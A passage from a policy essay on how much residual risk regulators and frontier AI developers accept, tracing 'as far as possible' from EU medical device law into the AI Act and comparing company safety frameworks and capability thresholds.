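| Three-quarters | 200 | 5 | 40 | 195 |
| Half | 90 | 2 | 45 | 88 |
| One quarter | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If "as far as possible" has no limit, the manufacturer must choose the lowest setting, which causes the fewest burns but makes the unit useless. The 2017 definition does not require the lowest setting, because the benefit-risk ratio would fall to zero there.

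The figures also show a flaw in the wording. Reducing the power from three-quarters to half raises the ratio from 40 to 45, so a literal reading would require the change, even though it would cause 110 more complications to prevent three burns. Three-quarters power is the sensible choice because it gives the greatest net benefit. ISO's later guidance comes closer to this by referring to the "balance" between benefit and risk. A regulator that copied the definition for AI would do better to refer to net benefit than to a ratio.

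Cost is a separate problem. Suppose a sensor could switch off the current when the pad came loose, preventing four of the five burns at three-quarters power, but added £1,000 to the cost of each operation. Over 10,000 operations it would cost £10 million, or £2.5 million for each burn prevented. That is about 18 times the £140,000 at which HSE's draft checklist valued preventing a major injury. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, ALARP would allow the manufacturer to leave out the sensor, but CEN's 2012 interpretation would not.

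The 2017 definition also appears to require the sensor, because it makes the unit safer without making it less effective. The manufacturer might reply that hospitals could no longer afford the unit, so patients would lose its benefits. But the Regulation mainly concerns benefits to the patient or user of a device, and it is unclear whether these include benefits to people who never receive one. The definition therefore does not require a manufacturer to make its device useless, but it leaves some doubt about whether the manufacturer can take cost into account.

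Benefits are easier to weigh against risks for a medical device than for a frontier AI model, because the patient who bears the risk is usually the one who receives the benefit, and a doctor can explain the choice beforehand.

### Three approaches in the new standard

ISO revised its standard, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices*, in December 2019. Under the revised standard, manufacturers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but ISO still does not specify an acceptable level. ISO also moved much of the old advice to a separate guidance document and defined "benefit" to include a positive effect on public health.

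O'Leary explains that a note in the new standard lets manufacturers reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, as low as reasonably achievable (a term from radiation protection), or as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. In the European edition, however, a 2021 annex requires the manufacturer's policy to follow the Regulation. O'Leary concludes that companies selling in the EU have only one practical choice, the 2017 definition, while companies elsewhere can choose among all three.

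The separate guidance, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), keeps economic practicability but narrows it. A precaution can fail the economic test if it would make the device so expensive that it becomes unavailable. The guidance ties this to "benefits for public health and for the society as a whole" and repeats the warning about unnecessary risk. It thus comes close to separating patients' access from the company's profits. That distinction would be useful for AI, where a developer may describe a delay as a loss to the public when much of the loss would be its own revenue.

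ISO also changed its advice on risks whose probability nobody can estimate. In 2007 it expected manufacturers to use ALARP for them. The newer guidance allows criteria based only on the severity of the harm. This avoids inventing a probability, but for frontier AI, every hazard that could kill millions would get the same severity rating, whether or not there was a plausible way for it to happen.

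### "State of the art" as the place to stop

Most manufacturers still need a more specific test than the benefit-risk ratio for deciding when they have reduced risk enough, and they commonly use the state of the art. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a set of answers from a British standards organisation that also certifies devices, explains that this means what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology and medicine", which need not be the most advanced solution available.

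A manufacturer can establish the state of the art from standards, research, official publications and comparisons with similar products. In ISO's examples, a device meets its criteria if its leakage current is within the limit set by an electrical safety standard, or if it survives a drop test at least as well as a similar device on the market. An engineer can check whether a device meets these criteria without estimating the value of a life or listing every possible precaution.

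The four end-points of 2014 partly survived in this form. *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, by Jos van Vroonhoven, advises companies to take their end-points for reduction "as far as possible" from state-of-the-art solutions in international standards, or from specific limits in local regulations. Where neither exists, they can use a chart of probability and severity. Van Vroonhoven, who works for the manufacturer Philips, belonged to the 2014 working group and led the international group responsible for the new standard.

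BSI's advice combines two different rules. BSI tells manufacturers to keep adding precautions until more would not reduce the risk further or would worsen the benefit-risk ratio. But it also accepts that they may not need further precautions if a risk is already as low as possible "when assessed against the criteria", which the manufacturer sets partly based on the state of the art. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the second rule by matching good practice, without finding out whether it could have reduced the risk further.

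In effect, AFAP has moved towards the British practice of starting from what experts already accept. But HSE expects operators of major hazards to go on to ask what more they can do, and a manufacturer that treats the state of the art as its end-point need not do so. The approach also does not clearly demand more from companies that know more than their competitors, whereas the Supreme Court demanded more of Meridian and Pretty Polly for that reason in *Baker*.

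Cost can also influence the outcome without being mentioned. Companies tend not to adopt precautions that make their products too expensive to sell, so those precautions are less likely to become generally accepted practice. BSI acknowledges that a device's cost may affect the evidence on the state of the art. A manufacturer can then comply by following its industry's past decisions about cost instead of making its own.

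One important advantage of the state of the art over a fixed limit is that it can become stricter. BSI tells manufacturers to reassess it throughout the life of a device and to update their criteria when it changes. A device that was safe enough when it went on sale may fall short once competitors offer the same benefit with less risk. This approach works best where there are many similar devices to compare and years of experience with them.

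Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticise the term as so vague that it is circular. It is unclear whether standards have to match existing technical capability or determine it. If they determine it, the experts who write the standards also decide what counts as possible under the law. This may be tolerable for leakage currents, which engineers understand well, but it is a more serious weakness where experts disagree or have little evidence.

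### Did the strict reading make patients safer?

Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that the strict reading encouraged companies to hide their reasoning about cost. Their most direct evidence comes from a trade magazine, where consultants told companies that wanted to consider the economic impact of risk to "create a separate document for that purpose". They also cite commentary that businesses were unlikely to ignore economics altogether.

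This shows that advisers saw a reason to keep cost out of the safety file, but not how many companies followed the advice or whether they rejected useful precautions as a result. The reason may also have been innocent, since ISO excludes business risk management from its standard and a company could reasonably record financial risks separately. The evidence that manufacturers fell back on the state of the art is stronger, because their certifiers and the people who wrote their standards openly recommended it.

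Even so, the concern about hidden reasoning is plausible. Under ALARP, a regulator can at least challenge a company's cost figures. If the law forbids any mention of cost, a company has an incentive to describe an expensive precaution as technically impracticable. An inspector who sees only that explanation will find it harder to judge whether the decision was justified. A strict rule could therefore make safety cases less honest without making products safer.

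No study appears to have measured whether the 2012 annexes or the 2017 definition changed the number of patients injured or killed by devices. Such a study would be difficult because the annexes applied across the EU at once, leaving no obvious comparison group within it, and manufacturers that sold the same design worldwide may have changed it everywhere or nowhere. The 2017 Regulation also changed many other rules. The claims that excluding cost protects patients and that it deprives them of useful devices therefore rest mainly on reasoning, not on data about patients.

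### The proposal to revise the Regulation

In December 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2025). According to the proposal, Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies, about 90 per cent of them small or medium-sized. These smaller companies have the most to gain from a clear rule for when they can stop reducing risk, since many cannot afford specialists to interpret "as far as possible". The proposal was still going through the legislative procedure in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

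It is unclear whether the proposal would alter the 2017 definition. Its stated aim is to simplify the rules and reduce their burden. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* that the proposal would move some products into lower risk classes, including reusable surgical instruments and, most notably, software. Notified bodies would be less involved in some cases. That change could matter more than a new definition, because manufacturers would still have to reduce risks as far as possible, but for some devices their decisions about where to stop would receive less outside scrutiny.

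## "As far as possible" in the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

Medical device law also supplied wording for the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. The proposal would have required providers (companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name) to reduce certain risks "as far as possible" (AFAP). The 2017 device Regulation requires this only to the extent that it does not worsen the benefit-risk ratio, but the Commission left that limit out. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament negotiated different wording before the Act became law in 2024.

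### From "possible" to "technically feasible"

The rule in Article 9 applies to high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, lists safety components in transport, robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and remote biometric identification.

Under the 2021 draft, the residual risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole had to be acceptable. The provider had to eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through design and development, then control the risks it could not eliminate, and finally inform users about what remained. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who compared the drafts, found no clear reason for the missing definition. They inferred that providers were not supposed to consider benefits that people might lose because of a precaution. This is plausible, given how strictly the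 Commission had read the same words for medical devices, but the omission may also have been careless drafting.

The Council mainly narrowed the range of risks that a provider had to manage. Parliament changed the criterion itself:

| Version | Risks the provider must manage | How far it must reduce them by design | Room for cost or benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Known and foreseeable risks | "As far as possible" | None mentioned |
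| Council, 2022 | Those "most likely to occur" that it can reasonably reduce | "As far as possible" | Only through the word "reasonably" |
| Parliament, 2023 | Reasonably foreseeable risks | "As far as technically feasible" | Provider weighs measures against the system's potential benefits |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks that it can reasonably reduce | "As far as technically feasible" | "An appropriate balance" in carrying out the Act's requirements |

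The Council's phrase "most likely to occur" would have been a serious mistake for catastrophic hazards, because a provider could have ignored an unlikely accident no matter how many people it might kill. The adopted Act does not contain the phrase.

### Whether cost may count

Article 9(5) of the adopted Act requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and separately requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable". A provider that has taken every feasible measure is therefore still barred from selling a system if the remaining risk is too high. The British statutes set no such limit. But the Act does not specify what level of risk is acceptable, and in most cases the provider makes that judgment.

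Parliament had wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, with help from experts and outside stakeholders where relevant. The final text dropped "reasonably" from this part of the article, moved the reference to stakeholders to a non-binding recital, and left out Parliament's proposal to weigh measures against the system's benefits.

Suppose AI software controls the chlorine in a city's water supply, and a second, independently built controller could check every dose. The second controller would cost €3 million over the life of the system and prevent harm worth €200,000 on average (both figures are invented). The cost is 15 times the benefit, so the provider could leave it out under ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10. Under Article 9 as worded, the provider must add the controller because engineers know how to build one.

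The provider could reply that the Act calls for "appropriate and targeted" measures and "an appropriate balance". But that balance is between the Act's own requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. The provider could invoke it if a second controller made the dosing less accurate, but probably not if the controller was only expensive. A recital supports the provider better. It says providers' measures should be "proportionate and effective", and proportionality is also a general principle of EU law.

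A court would probably not require unlimited spending for a trivial gain in safety, but a provider that rejected a feasible design change purely because of its cost would have a weak case. "Technically feasible" arguably excludes cost as a consideration more clearly than "possible" did, because ISO's device standard had treated technical and economic practicability separately. The European Court has not settled the question, and Article 9 does not yet apply to anyone.

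The old phrase also remains in Article 15, which requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions.

### The argument for reasonableness

Fraser and Bello y Villarino published their criticism in August 2023, while the institutions were still negotiating. They began with a problem that had troubled medical device companies: AFAP sets no point at which risk reduction can stop. AI systems can cause harm in ways that are hard to predict, and a developer can always add one more safeguard. Yet the Commission had promised a burden proportionate to the risk.

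They argued that because every provider has to stop reducing risk at some point, AFAP would encourage providers to hide their reasoning about cost, as in the device industry, and cite the state of the art as their official reason for stopping.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the state of the art in AI to mean whatever the largest technology companies were doing. Google had recently announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, to avoid falling behind OpenAI. They accepted that Google might have been too cautious before, but objected that competition, not the public interest, had prompted the change. If other providers took Google's practice as the standard, its commercial decision would help determine how much risk the law allowed.

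Their alternative comes from negligence law, which asks what a reasonable person would have done. Courts in common law countries consider how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, what a precaution would have cost, and how much the precaution would have reduced the usefulness of the activity. The last factor is why countries don't set a speed limit of five kilometres per hour, although it would prevent many deaths. Judges rarely put numbers on these factors. They mostly try to avoid an obvious disproportion between the precautions and the risk, in either direction.

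A provider that reasons this way has to state what a rejected safeguard would have cost and achieved, so others can challenge its decision. But Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted risk to count for more than cost, and thought providers should resolve uncertainty in favour of caution. They suggested ALARP as a possible compromise between the Commission and Parliament. They thought a disproportion factor that rises with the risk would suit AI, because some of its possible harms are very unlikely but very grave.

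Fraser and Bello y Villarino also thought that reasonableness would earn public trust only if the people applying it had the authority to do so. The Commission had once called the choice of an acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility". The AI Act leaves much of that choice to providers and to the committees that write technical standards, where industry experts dominate. Civil society groups often lack the money to take part, and some are not eligible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore wanted more involvement from affected groups and detailed guidance from a public regulator.

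### Who would check the provider's reasoning

One objection is that providers would use reasonableness to save money. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accepted that companies have an interest in resolving uncertainty in favour of lower costs. They also saw some value in AFAP as a signal that the EU would not tolerate reckless companies. In response, they proposed weighting the comparison towards safety.

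The weighting helps less when nobody knows the risk. As in HSE's chemical plant example, an estimate that is far too low can excuse a provider from a precaution it should take, even with a disproportion factor of 10. The provider could reach such an estimate without lying, because honest experts can disagree widely about a catastrophe that has never happened, and it could choose whichever of their estimates is most convenient.

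AFAP is harder to evade in this situation, at least for safeguards that already exist, because a provider can't easily call a measure impossible if a competitor uses it. AFAP loses much of this advantage for a safeguard that nobody has tried, because the provider may know far more than the regulator about whether it would work.

It is also doubtful whether courts and regulators could judge the provider's comparison. Critics of negligence law say that judges are poorly placed to weigh costs and benefits in the design of complex systems, and that the "reasonable person" can disguise a judge's own preferences. Judges at least know what accident happened, while an AI provider has to make the comparison before anyone has used the system. Fraser and Bello y Villarino called this a strong objection but thought that guidance and wider participation could overcome it.

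That reply is only partly convincing. Public guidance can set how much weight to give a death or a lost benefit, but an inspector can't learn from it how likely a particular system is to fail. The Act also lets providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products certify their own compliance, so an inspector may never read the comparison unless something goes wrong. British law handles this better, because employers bear the burden of proof and HSE checks offshore safety cases in advance.

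On balance, reasonableness is the better criterion if an independent party can examine the provider's estimates before release. Otherwise, a duty to adopt every feasible safeguard has the advantage of relying less on those estimates. There is no experience with Article 9 to test either claim, and the evidence about concealed costs comes from medical devices.

### Reading Article 9 as ALARP

*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, an article published in a Cambridge University Press journal after the Act's wording was final, argues that the adopted text already contains the ALARP principle. It compares the Act's categories to HSE's three regions of risk. Prohibited uses, such as social scoring, correspond to the intolerable region. High-risk systems are tolerable if the provider reduces their risk to ALARP, and most other systems are broadly acceptable.

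The comparison fits the Act's general structure better than it fits individual systems. HSE places an activity in a region according to how much risk it poses, whereas the AI Act classifies most systems by use. Two CV-sorting tools are both high-risk even if one is far more likely to discriminate.

The legal case for reading the gross disproportion test into Article 9 is also weak. Article 9 does not contain the phrase, and the Commission had rejected ALARP for medical devices. The article relies mostly on the words "appropriate" and "proportionate". These words justify some limit on what a provider must spend, but an ordinary comparison of cost and benefit would fit them as well as the British test does.

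In another of the article's examples, an AI controlling an electricity grid could still cause a blackout under a very rare condition. If other companies have solved the problem, the provider should solve it too. If nobody knows how, the provider might argue, according to the article, that the risk is ALARP and "thus acceptable until new solutions emerge". That conclusion does not follow from Article 9 of the Act, which also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. It would be a particularly bad rule for frontier AI, where the most worrying hazards are the ones nobody knows how to control.

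The article also points to a recital under which providers need not train a system further to address foreseeable misuse, although the Act encourages them to consider it. This may be sensible for a CV-sorting tool, but training a frontier model to refuse dangerous requests is one of the main safeguards.

### Frontier models have a different duty

Article 9 would not normally govern the release of a model such as GPT-6 Astra. The 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added a separate chapter for them during the negotiations. The most capable fall under Article 55, which covers models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations.

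Article 55 requires developers to test their models, including with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". These are large-scale risks that arise from the models' most advanced capabilities. Examples in a recital include loss of human control and help with biological weapons.

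The duty in Article 55 is broader than the one in Article 9 in that it covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, and it isn't limited to an intended purpose, which a general-purpose model hardly has. But Article 55 does not specify how far the developer must reduce a risk or require the remaining risk to be acceptable. On a literal reading, a safeguard that lowered the chance of an engineered pandemic by 1 per cent would "mitigate" the risk. A court would surely expect more, given the purpose of the Act, but the article contains none of the three criteria for deciding how much more.

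Under the Act's text, a company that sells CV-sorting software therefore has a stricter duty than one whose model might help someone start a pandemic. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to fill in some of what Article 55 leaves open. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's rules on who in a company should oversee, own, monitor and check systemic risks.

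Both duties can apply when another company builds a high-risk system on top of a frontier model. That company must comply with Article 9, and the model's developer must agree in writing to give it the necessary information and technical access. But the company has to manage only the risks of its own system. For example, a hospital supplier that uses a frontier model to sort patients by urgency does not have to manage the risk of terrorists misusing the same model.

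### Where the rules stand in December 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Article 9 does not yet apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives its new start date as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as CV sorting, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate.

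The delay comes from an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the text published by the Council of the European Union. The Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the wording of Article 9. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complained that the EU had merely bought time and left its excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Raposo is right that the EU merely bought time, at least for the acceptability criterion.

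Under one amendment, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may then limit the duties in Article 9 for those products. If it did so for medical devices, their manufacturers could go back to the 2017 definition of AFAP, with its benefit-risk ratio.

Missing technical standards were a main reason for the delay. CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Their draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, went out for comment in May 2026. It is meant to turn Article 9 into a procedure that companies can follow. Once the Commission has listed the standard, companies that follow it would get the same presumption of compliance that a harmonised device standard gives.

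According to its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO took the same approach for medical devices. The draft defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society" and treats "tolerable" as a synonym, although HSE separates the two. The draft describes consulting affected people as useful when a provider sets its criteria. That partly answers Fraser and Bello y Villarino's concern about legitimacy, but the provider still has to work out what society's values imply for its own product.

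The standard's planned publication date is 30 March 2027, but it may slip. Comments closed in Finland on 9 July 2026, according to the standards body SFS (2026), but in Germany not until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A related draft on quality management received 1,288 comments and then failed its first vote, according to the European trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The consultation on that draft ended in January 2026, and the standard appeared in October. If the risk management standard also took nine months from the end of the German consultation, it would appear in August 2027, less than four months before Article 9 starts to apply.

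CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up work on the standards. If the first vote is positive, they can skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. A valid criticism of how providers set their acceptability criteria might therefore have no effect on the first version that companies use. The public also has trouble following the process. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make sure that the standards organisations work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

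As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. It refers developers to the Code of Practice instead, but according to the European Parliament timeline, following the Code does not create a presumption that a developer has complied with the law.

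## Thresholds for frontier models, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI developers began writing their own safety rules before the EU had any that applied to them. They based most of these rules on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. These thresholds do not determine how much risk may remain after the developer acts, so the developer still needs an acceptability criterion.

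### The first company policies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first one, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to September of that year. In it, Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the British research institute GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

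OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework later in 2023. Fortune (2025) reports that the company originally ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium risk". OpenAI called its levels risk thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues point out that the company defined them by what a model could do, not by the likelihood and severity of harm. Google DeepMind followed with its own framework in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy.

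The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". HSE uses the same word for its top region of risk but attached numbers to it, such as a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death for a member of the public. The companies could define their thresholds by estimates of risk, model capabilities, safeguards or the setting in which people would use a model, and nearly all chose capabilities. By late 2025, twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, had published policies.

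### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper shortly after the Seoul summit, and their main contribution was to separate three kinds of threshold that people tended to confuse:

| Threshold | What it measures | Main weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The amount of calculation used to train a model | Only loosely related to risk | To pick out models that need a closer look |
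| Capability | What the model can do | Leaves out who might misuse it and how well society can defend itself | To trigger safeguards or a pause |
| Risk | The likelihood and severity of harm | Very hard to estimate | To help decide where the capability thresholds should be |

The AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 calculations, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set one of 10^26. A developer can work out before training whether a model will exceed these thresholds, which is their great advantage, but neither is an acceptability criterion.

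A risk threshold for AI is a numerical limit on risk. The paper's strongest argument for one is that it concerns the harm itself. A company that sets capability thresholds without considering how likely harm is may restrict a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one. It may also accept much more risk from cyberattacks than from pathogens without noticing, because it has no common unit for comparing them. A company that fixes its limit in advance will also find it harder to decide that whatever risk it finds in a finished model is acceptable.

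The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Another is that a general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to foresee. Koessler and colleagues accept this but suggest confining the limit to single events that would cause large-scale harm, especially where no company further down the supply chain could be held responsible. To guard against artificially low estimates, they propose giving each step of an attack to a different assessor. For example, one would estimate how much a model helps people obtain a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it. This makes it harder to aim for a convenient total, although the company may still choose the assessors and combine their estimates.

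Setting a limit also requires uncomfortable judgments about how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. A convincing reply is that companies already make these judgments, without stating them, every time they release a model.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Because of the problems with estimates, Koessler and colleagues advise companies to use risk thresholds mainly to set their capability thresholds, and to base release decisions on the capability thresholds. A company would first choose a risk limit, then model how a given capability could lead to harm and find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

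Suppose a developer decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people, and estimates that 50 groups a year would attempt one. (All figures here are invented.) A model that can only summarise textbooks raises each group's chance of success by 1 in a million. That adds about 50 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit. A model that can also correct mistakes in laboratory work raises each group's chance by 1 in 10,000. That adds about 1 in 200, which is 50 times the limit. The developer would set its capability threshold at the ability to correct laboratory mistakes, and a model that reached it would need safeguards that stopped 98 per cent of the groups.

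If 500 groups made an attempt instead of 50, even the textbook model would exceed the limit by a factor of five. The developer has no good way of knowing how many groups would try. Governments may know more about this from their intelligence services, but they know less than the developer about the model. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not settle them.

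A limit also has to specify which harms it covers and over what period. American regulators of rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. An AI developer that applied the single limit separately to each of three hazards would allow itself roughly three times the risk. A limit on harm within 12 months of release would fit a company's business year, but it could miss harm from a weapon that took several years to build.

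### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Article 55 of the AI Act leaves open how far developers must reduce systemic risks. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Commitment 4, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, requires each signatory to specify criteria for accepting systemic risks, determine whether its model meets those criteria, and decide on that basis whether to proceed with developing, selling or using it. Another commitment requires safeguards that make the risks acceptable.

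The Code therefore requires every signatory to have an acceptability criterion but lets the company choose which, as ISO did with medical devices. The Code's more detailed measures call for measurable risk tiers and safety margins. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Code and Californian law, shows both in practice.

OpenAI divides cyber risk into three tiers. In the lowest, a model gives about as much help as public sources or some technical assistance with known methods of attack. In the middle tier, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In the highest, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and exploit them without human intervention. The tiers describe a model's abilities and do not include a probability of harm. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory and has not yet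 set any for harmful manipulation.

OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule out that the model has done so. This safety margin is a sensible precaution against underestimating a model's ability, but it does not apply to the risk that remains after safeguards. J. Bowen's 1975 proposal, which called for very high confidence that the risk was below the limit, would have covered both.

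The Code also exempts signatories from its requirement to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can already download. This is reasonable for a weak model, since a thief would gain little. But the exemption extends to more powerful models each time someone releases a better one for download.

Companies must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, so officials can at least see the reasoning. The Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old, so the EU's courts have not had time to rule on what "acceptable" means. Since following the Code does not guarantee compliance with the Act, the Commission could still reject a criterion it found too lax.

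### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed comparison of company policies is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French organisation SaferAI. It scored twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent.

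Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it would accept, stated as a probability and severity of harm. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them by any measurable condition, numerical or otherwise. Even a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 28 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75 per cent for governance.

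The overall scores deserve some caution. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a risk management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, helped write, so a low score partly reflects how far a company is from SaferAI's ideal. They also scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. Neither point much weakens the finding on risk tolerance, because anyone can check whether a policy contains a number.

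Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, giving this comparison a larger role.

### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July explains why Anthropic dropped this commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

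Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which developers would have to make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, but it does not promise to follow this standard on its own. It has promised to delay its most capable models in two cases. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay them until it can make such an argument. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make one, it will delay them until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

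ALARP can require safeguards that weighing risks against benefits does not. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth £10 billion and cause expected harm worth £1 billion, and a safeguard costing £10 million would halve the harm (these figures are also invented). A developer weighing risks against benefits could release the model without the safeguard, because the benefits already outweigh the harm. Under ALARP, it would have to add the safeguard, which prevents harm worth 50 times its cost. Anthropic separately lists safeguards it intends to maintain, such as filters against help with biological weapons, but its test for accepting the remaining risk would not by itself require the next cheap improvement.

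OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. "Minimize" alone would be close to AFAP, but "sufficiently" allows the company to stop earlier. An internal group of OpenAI's leaders advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and senior management decides. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It doesn't specify how unlikely such harm must be, which a numerical limit on risk would also require.

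OpenAI's rule for its highest capability level, "Critical", is firmer. The company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It first faced this rule in August 2026, when early evidence suggested that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security, while much of the rest stopped until it could meet the new requirements. Monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the activity it covered.

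On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, and OpenAI released the model later that month. This is fairly good evidence that a capability threshold can make a company accept a slowdown, although an incident involving another AI company, Hugging Face, also contributed. The threshold determined when OpenAI had to act, but OpenAI both wrote the new safeguards and judged whether they were enough for it to continue.

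Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model as acceptable if it has reached none of the framework's capability levels. If a model has reached one, Google asks whether safeguards have brought the remaining risk to "an acceptable level", which is circular. Its list of considerations is more informative and includes how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, how often similar harm has happened before, and what other public models can do. Google also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Of the three policies, this is the closest to ALARP, but it lacks the extra weight that the gross disproportion test gives to safety. It resembles the test that the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce proposed for British reactors in 2025.

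| Company | When it accepts the remaining risk | Closest criterion | How rivals' models count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefits justify the risks | None of the three | May support a decision to proceed, with extra approval |
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A limit without a number | May justify weaker safeguards, on three conditions |
| Google | Proportionate safeguards make the risk "acceptable" | ALARP without gross disproportion | One consideration when judging misuse |

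None of the three companies has adopted AFAP or a numerical limit, and all three allow for marginal risk, the risk a model adds over a chosen baseline.

### How small additions become a large risk

The argument for marginal risk is that if terrorists can already download a model that answers their questions, a second company prevents little harm by refusing to answer them, and may deprive honest users of something useful. OpenAI's policy allows for this case by letting the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

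The objection is that the baseline rises with every release. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" problem, in which the total risk grows undetected because each company examines only its own addition. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and three companies each release four models a year. If each model may add 1 in 100,000, the total after three years is about 1 in 2,200. If each may instead raise the existing risk by 10 per cent, the total is about 1 in 320, roughly 31 times the starting level.

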